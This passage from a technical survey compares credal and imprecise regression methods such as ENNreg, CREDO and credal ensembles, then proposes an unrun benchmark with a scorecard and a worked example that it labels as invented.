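*An evidential time-to-event prediction model based on Gaussian random fuzzy numbers* (2024) extends ENNreg to survival times, some of which are known only to exceed a certain value. It replaces the squared error with three standard survival metrics for accuracy and calibration, and leaves studying the precision output to future work.

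### Protocols without a common metric

| Method | Output | Test data | Metrics | Compared with |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Likelihood-based imprecise regression | Set of curves | Survey of age and income | Extent of the plausible set | None of the methods below |
| ENNreg | P-box | 4 UCI datasets, 1 simulated curve | Squared error, coverage on the simulated curve | 6 regression methods |
| ENNreg for survival times | P-box for the logarithm of time | 2 medical datasets | Concordance index, integrated Brier score, binomial log-likelihood | Other survival models |
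| CREDO | Interval | 12 datasets | Coverage, interval score, length ratio | 5 conformal methods |

Of these four protocols, only those of CREDO and the original ENNreg share a metric. Both report interval coverage, though ENNreg does so only on the simulated curve. Both papers also use the concrete data, but one reports a squared error and the other an interval score, and neither can be converted into the other. A fifth method, the credal version of a Gaussian ensemble that Wang and colleagues sketch, has not yet been tested on regression.

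### One set of predictions, two representations

Credal classification has better-controlled experiments. In *Set-based v.s. Distribution-based Representations of Epistemic Uncertainty*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) removed the problem that affects the CREDO comparison by building both representations from the same predictions. They trained six kinds of ensemble or Bayesian network on images, ten times each. For every image, they collected 4 to 10 sets of class probabilities, either from ensemble members or from repeated passes of a network. They weighted these predictions equally to form a second-order distribution. To form a credal set, they took the lowest and highest probability for each class and included every distribution within those limits.

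They then applied three measures of epistemic uncertainty to each representation, in four tests of selective prediction and four of out-of-distribution detection. These are the averages for networks trained on CIFAR-10, where the unfamiliar images were photographs of house numbers:

| Measure | Representation | Selective prediction (area under accuracy curve) | Unfamiliar images (AUROC) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
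| Wasserstein distance | Distribution | 0.9823 | 0.817 |
| Label-wise variance | Distribution | 0.9815 | 0.769 |
| Mutual information | Distribution | 0.9807 | 0.766 |
| Generalised Hartley | Credal set | 0.9822 | 0.830 |
| Maximum mean imprecision | Credal set | 0.9819 | 0.804 |
| Entropy difference | Credal set | 0.9764 | 0.780 |

In significance tests across the six kinds of network, the Wasserstein distance won most often in all four selective-prediction tests, and the Hartley measure won most often in all four detection tests. Neither representation was better in general. The choice of measure mattered more than the choice of representation, at least in this detection test. The best measures of the two representations differed there by 0.013, while the measures within each representation differed by about 0.05. In selective prediction, the best measures of the two representations were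 never more than 0.0003 apart. The significance tests count a small but consistent difference as a win, so the number of wins overstates how much a user would gain.

The experiment does not fully isolate the effect of the representation. Each measure works with either a distribution or a credal set, but not both, so changing the representation also means changing the measure.

Most of this design would carry over to regression. A single ensemble of Gaussians can give both a second-order distribution and a p-box. For the solubility networks, the epistemic variance of 2.67 and the p-box area of 4.0 mg/L already come from the same predictions, so testers could compare how well each ranks the errors. They would need to replace accuracy with the size of the error, and the Hartley measure with one that does not count classes.

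In this comparison, the members' disagreement determined the size of the credal sets. *Efficient Credal Prediction through Decalibration* (Hofman, Löhr and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that lets the user choose the size instead. It starts from one trained classifier and shifts the score of each class up and down until the likelihood of the training data falls to a chosen fraction of its original value. Varying the fraction traces a curve of how often the sets contain the true label distribution against how large they are. On CIFAR-10, the curve was better than the results of three competing methods, offering sets that were smaller, more often right, or both. With such a curve, testers don't have to fix how much larger a set may be in return for containing the true distribution more often. The same plot would work for p-boxes wherever testers can check containment.

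### Judging credal sets by the worst losses

*Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues, 2026) evaluates credal sets by how well they prevent large losses. The metric is the conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), the average loss among the worst cases, such as the worst 5%. The sets widen when few training examples resemble the input. A decision rule then chooses the prediction that keeps large losses lowest under the least favourable distribution in the set.

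In a test on increasingly corrupted medical images, the method matched or beat all competitors on CVaR for the worst 1%, 5% and 20% of cases. Its average loss was slightly higher on mildly corrupted images and lower on badly corrupted ones. One competitor used a different credal set with the same decision rule, which helps separate the effect of the set from that of the rule.

A simulated driving task shows the difference between credal sets and single estimates more clearly. A short route crosses three hazardous cells and ends in a crash about 27% of the time, while a longer route is safe. Two agents minimised the same conditional value at risk (CVaR), one using a credal set for the crash probability in each cell and the other a single estimate. After five visits to a cell without a crash, the single estimate is 0, while a credal set of all probabilities with at least half the maximum likelihood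 runs from 0 to 13%. The agent with the single estimate took the dangerous route when it had few observations of the hazard, and the credal agent never crashed.

The task favours caution, however. The credal agent chose the detour at every stage, so an agent that always refused short cuts would have had the same crash rate. A second map with a harmless but rarely observed short cut would show how much caution worsens the credal agent's performance when there is no danger. The length ratio also rewards caution without checking whether it was necessary.

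CVaR is easy to apply to regression because it requires only a list of losses, which could be squared errors or the chemist's costs. It needs a large test set, though, since the worst 1% of 1,000 compounds is only ten. The comparison with and without the credal set can also be made in regression. For CREDO, this would mean keeping the network and the conformal step but replacing the envelope with the network's average quantiles.

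## What would a benchmark need to compare all these methods?

A search in December 2026 found no benchmark for credal or imprecise regression. Two projects come close. Wizgall and colleagues test regression methods against known uncertainty, but none of their 17 methods returns a credal set. Hofman and colleagues compare credal, second-order and conformal methods in one library, but test the credal ones only on classification.

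The protocol below is therefore a proposal that nobody has run. Most of its parts come from published work.

### One format for every method

For each test input, every method returns a lower and an upper bound, F_low and F_up, on the cumulative distribution function at a fixed grid of target values. The two bounds coincide for a precise model. This format extends the common histogram format that Landsgesell and colleagues use for precise models.

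Testers standardise the target with the mean and standard deviation of the training data, so the same grid can be used for every dataset. The grid could run from −5 to 5 in steps of 0.01, with finer steps where forecasts are very sharp. *Conformalised imprecise inference for robust extrapolation under limited data* (Chen and Ferson, 2026) instead divides by the distance between the target's 5th and 95th percentiles, which a few extreme values barely affect. For a Gaussian target this distance is 3.29 standard deviations, so areas in the two units differ by that factor.

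Methods that return only an interval fit this format badly. A central 90% interval fixes the cumulative distribution at only two points. If the interval is 2.2 wide and lies in the middle of the grid, the area between the loosest bounds consistent with it is about 2.4, however much information the method has about the rest of the distribution. Cabezas and colleagues could run CREDO at many coverage levels to fill in the curves. The benchmark should compare other interval methods only on coverage, width and decisions that require only an interval.

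### Four kinds of data

| Data | Possible source | Can test | Cannot test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simulated | Real inputs with artificial targets | Everything, including containment and the split between noise and ignorance | Whether real targets behave like the simulated ones |
| Repeated measurements | Age guesses for photographs, solubility from several laboratories | Noise estimates, errors in the predicted mean, large failures of containment | Small failures of containment |
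| Ordinary tables | The 101 datasets of ScoringBench | Fit, coverage, ranking, decisions | Containment and the split |
| Shifted | Test inputs far from the training data, or from another source | Whether uncertainty grows when errors do | Kinds of shift that the data leave out |

The simulated part of the benchmark could reuse the tasks of Wizgall and colleagues, who keep the inputs of 13 real tables and draw the true function from Gaussian processes, Bayesian trees or small Bayesian neural networks. Combining these with four noise patterns and two ways of leaving gaps in the training data gives 312 tasks.

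Their main target for epistemic uncertainty is the expected excess error of the model's prediction across all functions that are plausible given the training data. If the plausible values at one input have a mean of 10 mg/L and a variance of 1, and the model predicts 12, the target is 1 + 2² = 5. If the true value happens to be 12, the model's actual excess error is zero, but the target is still 5 because the training data don't determine the true value.

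Repeated measurements exist for at least one numerical target outside chemistry. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* uses APPA-REAL, a collection of face photographs with several people's guesses of each person's age, and treats the guesses as a distribution over whole years. But even with 40 independent measurements of a continuous quantity at one input, the largest gap between the observed and true cumulative distributions exceeds 21 percentage points about 5% of the time. A tester can therefore detect an error in a p-box at that input only if the error is large.

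The shifted part of the benchmark needs more than one kind of shift. Wizgall and colleagues trained models on white wines and used their epistemic uncertainty to pick out red ones. Red wines lie so far from white ones that a simple distance measure separated them almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.98. The ranking of the methods closely matched their ranking against known uncertainty. Among red and white wines at similar distances from the training data, the two rankings largely stopped agreeing. Ensembles now did best, while the two methods that had tracked the known uncertainty most closely gave estimates that were hardly more uncertain for red wines.

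### Separate scores

The scorecard has six parts:

- **Fit:** the CRPS of the midpoint curve, (F_low + F_up)/2. For the three solubility networks, this curve is at 0.57 at 10 mg/L, close to the 0.55 of their plain average.
- **Conditional coverage:** the average absolute gap between 90% and the actual coverage in each region of inputs. The interval runs from the point where F_up reaches 5% to the point where F_low reaches 95%.
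- **Ranking:** the normalised area that *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* uses for abstention. It works like the prediction-rejection ratio, but with the excess error over the best possible prediction in place of the total error.
- **Containment:** the share of inputs at which the p-box contains the true distribution, with a tolerance of one percentage point.
- **Imprecision:** the average area between the curves.
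- **Decisions:** the average loss in at least two tasks.

In one decision task, the user can abstain for a fixed penalty, as in the experiments of Schneider and colleagues. With a p-box, the user accepts the prediction only if the largest expected squared error consistent with the p-box is no higher than this penalty.

In the other task, a factory orders solvent before it knows how much it will need. Each unit left over costs 1 and each missing unit costs 19. With a known distribution, the best order is its 95% quantile. With a p-box, the factory orders the amount at which F_low reaches 95%. This task needs only the upper limit of a 90% interval, so interval methods can be included.

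The benchmark should not add these scores into one total, because a total requires choosing how heavily to penalize imprecision. That choice could reverse the ranking, as with λ in the score of Manchingal and colleagues.

### Comparing like with like

A credal method can score well because its networks predict well. Sluijterman and colleagues give an example from precise regression, where Monte Carlo dropout matched or beat an older method's log-likelihood on ten datasets. It also had a lower RMSE on nine of them, so its uncertainty estimates may not have been better.

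The benchmark should therefore mainly compare a credal set with the plain average of its own members, as Wang and colleagues did when they compared sets with distributions in classification. It should also include a separately trained deep ensemble, because a method that trains its members in an unusual way may weaken their average.

Testers also need to hold the number of ensemble members constant. *Credal Wrapper for Uncertainty Modelling in Sparse Geological Data* (2026) reports that the width of credal intervals was a better guide to epistemic uncertainty than the members' average when there were few members but not when there were many, and that this advantage did not depend on the amount of data. An ensemble's envelope also widens as it gains members, even without additional data. If the members' means follow a Gaussian, their expected range is 2.3 standard deviations for 5 members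 and 4.5 for 50.

Testers should report interval results before and after conformal adjustment, since the adjustment can hide errors in the credal set. They should compare widths only at equal coverage, and areas only at equal containment.

Chen and Ferson's results show why a benchmark needs to measure the width of the bounds as well as coverage and calibration error. Their method turns an ensemble's envelope into a wider p-box, especially for inputs far from the training data. It covered 100% of outcomes on all eight datasets, with a calibration error of 0.00 or 0.01. But on the naval propulsion data, the average area between the bounds was 235 times the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile of the target. Ordinary mixtures of distributions from the same kind of ensemble also covered 100% of outcomes there, with no imprecision. The mixtures had a higher calibration error, 0.24, but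 that error measures how far the pooled predictions are from a uniform distribution. If only the area outside the box counts, a box wide enough to allow any distribution scores 0.

### A worked scorecard

The following numbers are invented, but they all follow from one small example. Three networks make predictions for a standardised target. Each returns a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.5, which is also the true noise level. Their means are m − w, m and m + w, where m is the prediction and w depends on the region:

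| Region | Share of inputs | w | True mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Familiar | 60% | 0.1 | m |
| Sparse | 30% | 0.6 | m − 0.6 or m + 0.6, equally often |
| Blind spot | 10% | 0.1 | m − 1 or m + 1, equally often |

In the sparse region, one of the outer networks is right, but nobody knows which. In the blind spot, all three networks agree but are wrong. Outcomes follow a standard Gaussian in each region.

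The precise ensemble replaces the three curves with one Gaussian of the same mean and variance. The credal method takes the envelope of the three curves. The vacuous set allows every distribution on the grid.

| Score (invented example) | Precise ensemble | Credal set | Vacuous set |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fit (CRPS) | 0.38 | 0.38 | 2.50 |
| Coverage gap before adjustment, in points | 6.6 | 8.2 | 10.0 |
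| Coverage gap after adjustment, in points | 8.0 | 8.7 | 0.0 |
| Interval width after adjustment | 2.19 | 2.21 | 3.29 |
| Ranking (0 is best, 1 is random) | 0.68 | 0.68 | 1.00 |
| Containment | 60% | 90% | 100% |
| Imprecision (area) | 0 | 0.50 | 10 |
| Loss with abstention at a cost of 0.5 | 0.458 | 0.425 | 0.500 |
| Cost of ordering solvent | 1.44 | 1.42 | 5.00 |

The precise ensemble has no imprecision, the smallest coverage gap before adjustment and slightly narrower intervals afterwards. The credal set does best on both decisions. The two tie on fit and ranking because they use the same networks and neither detects the blind spot.

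The vacuous set scores best on containment. It also has the smallest coverage gap after adjustment, because the conformal step turns it into the same interval, from −1.645 to 1.645, for every input, and that interval covers 90% of outcomes in each region. However, the interval is 50% wider than the others, and its constant width cannot be used to rank inputs by uncertainty.

A developer can easily game most of these columns, but doing so worsens the score in another. The vacuous set has perfect containment but the largest area, and the precise ensemble has no area but only 60% containment. Drawing a huge box around a good midpoint curve doesn't harm the fit, and multiplying every area by ten doesn't change the ranking, but both increase the imprecision.

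The containment figures of 60% and 90% are not directly comparable, because the credal set has a larger area. For a fairer comparison, testers can turn the precise ensemble into a p-box by shifting its curve by a fixed amount in both directions. A shift of 0.9 raises containment to 90%, but the area is then 1.8, compared with 0.50 for the credal set. Shifting the curve in proportion to the networks' disagreement is a better alternative, because it reaches 90% with an area of 0.75. The credal set still needs less area in this example, but the gap is much smaller.

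The result for abstention depends heavily on the cost:

| Cost of abstaining | Precise ensemble | Credal set | Vacuous set |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 | 0.365 | 0.300 | 0.300 |
| 0.5 | 0.458 | 0.425 | 0.500 |
| 0.8 | 0.458 | 0.515 | 0.800 |

When the penalty for abstaining is 0.3, a user of either set always abstains, which is the best of the three policies because it avoids the large errors in the blind spot. When the penalty is 0.8, a user of the credal set still abstains in the sparse region, although accepting the predictions there would give an average loss of only 0.61. A benchmark that tested only one penalty could make any of the methods look good.

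### How many seeds and datasets?

Wizgall and colleagues repeat each task with ten random seeds, which is a reasonable minimum. Doing this for all 312 tasks would take 3,120 training runs per method, or 31,200 networks for an ensemble of ten. The benchmark would probably need a smaller set of tasks for methods that require a lot of compute.

Testers should average the repetitions within each dataset before comparing datasets, as ScoringBench does. They can then count how often a credal method beats its members' average. If the two were equally good, each would win on about half of the datasets. A difference is significant at the 5% level if one of them wins on at least 11 of 13 datasets, or 61 of 101. With 13 datasets, the test can therefore detect only a very consistent advantage.

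A scorecard with nine rows is also more likely to show a difference by chance. If the tests were independent and each used a 5% significance level, two equally good methods would differ significantly on at least one row 37% of the time. Testers should name the few comparisons that matter most before they see any results. Landsgesell and colleagues likewise argue that developers should know the evaluation score in advance, since it affects how they train their models.

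### Objections

Simulated data may favour methods that share the simulator's assumptions. Wizgall and colleagues found that methods ranked higher when the true function came from a family like their own, but the best and worst methods were the same under all three function families. Agreement between the three rankings for epistemic uncertainty was 0.81, where 1 means identical rankings. This corresponds to an average rank correlation of about 0.72 between pairs of families.

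This is more reassuring about rankings than about containment. In the worked example, every network had the correct noise level and bell shape, so whether the credal set contained the truth depended only on the mean. With skewed or two-peaked noise, the same set might contain the truth far less often. The simulations therefore need several noise shapes, and testers should publish results for each. Even then, all the simulated functions could differ from real ones in the same way, so winning only on simulated data is weak evidence that a method will do well on real data.

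A more technical objection is that a p-box discards some of the information in the credal set. For the three solubility networks, the credal set gives a probability of 0.16 to 0.68 that the value is between 9 and 11 mg/L, while the p-box allows anything from 0 to 0.93. The missing information also affects decisions. In the worked example, at an abstention cost of 0.8, a user with the full credal set would accept every prediction and lose 0.458 instead of 0.515.

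The common format works for questions about a single threshold, where the p-box and the credal set give the same bounds. For other questions, methods with a finite number of members could also submit each member's distribution. Testers could then check whether some mixture of these distributions matches the truth, and base decisions on the full set. Submitting them should be an optional addition to the common format, because requiring it would exclude methods such as ENNreg that have no such list.

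Choosing the decisions and their costs also requires judgements that a neutral score was supposed to avoid, but standard scores already contain such judgements. The NLL, for example, implicitly weights abstention costs. A benchmark can leave part of the choice to its users by plotting each method's loss against the cost, so that they can find the loss at their own cost. The rule for acting on a set is still a choice. The worked example uses a worst-case rule, as Löhr and colleagues do, and a less cautious rule would change the credal set's losses.

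Finally, developers will tune their methods to any fixed benchmark. If someone submits 20 equally good versions of a model, the best score will on average be 1.9 standard errors better than the model's true performance, assuming independent Gaussian errors. ScoringBench has a public leaderboard that records every change, and its developers have added five models since their snapshot of September 2026. These updates keep the list of models current, but the datasets remain public, so developers can still tune to them.

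The simulated part protects better against tuning, because testers can draw new functions and outcomes for each round. Developers could still tune their methods to the three families, but not to particular answers. Real datasets are harder to replace, especially those with repeated measurements. Testers could keep some of them hidden and run the submitted code themselves, but this would make the results harder for others to check.
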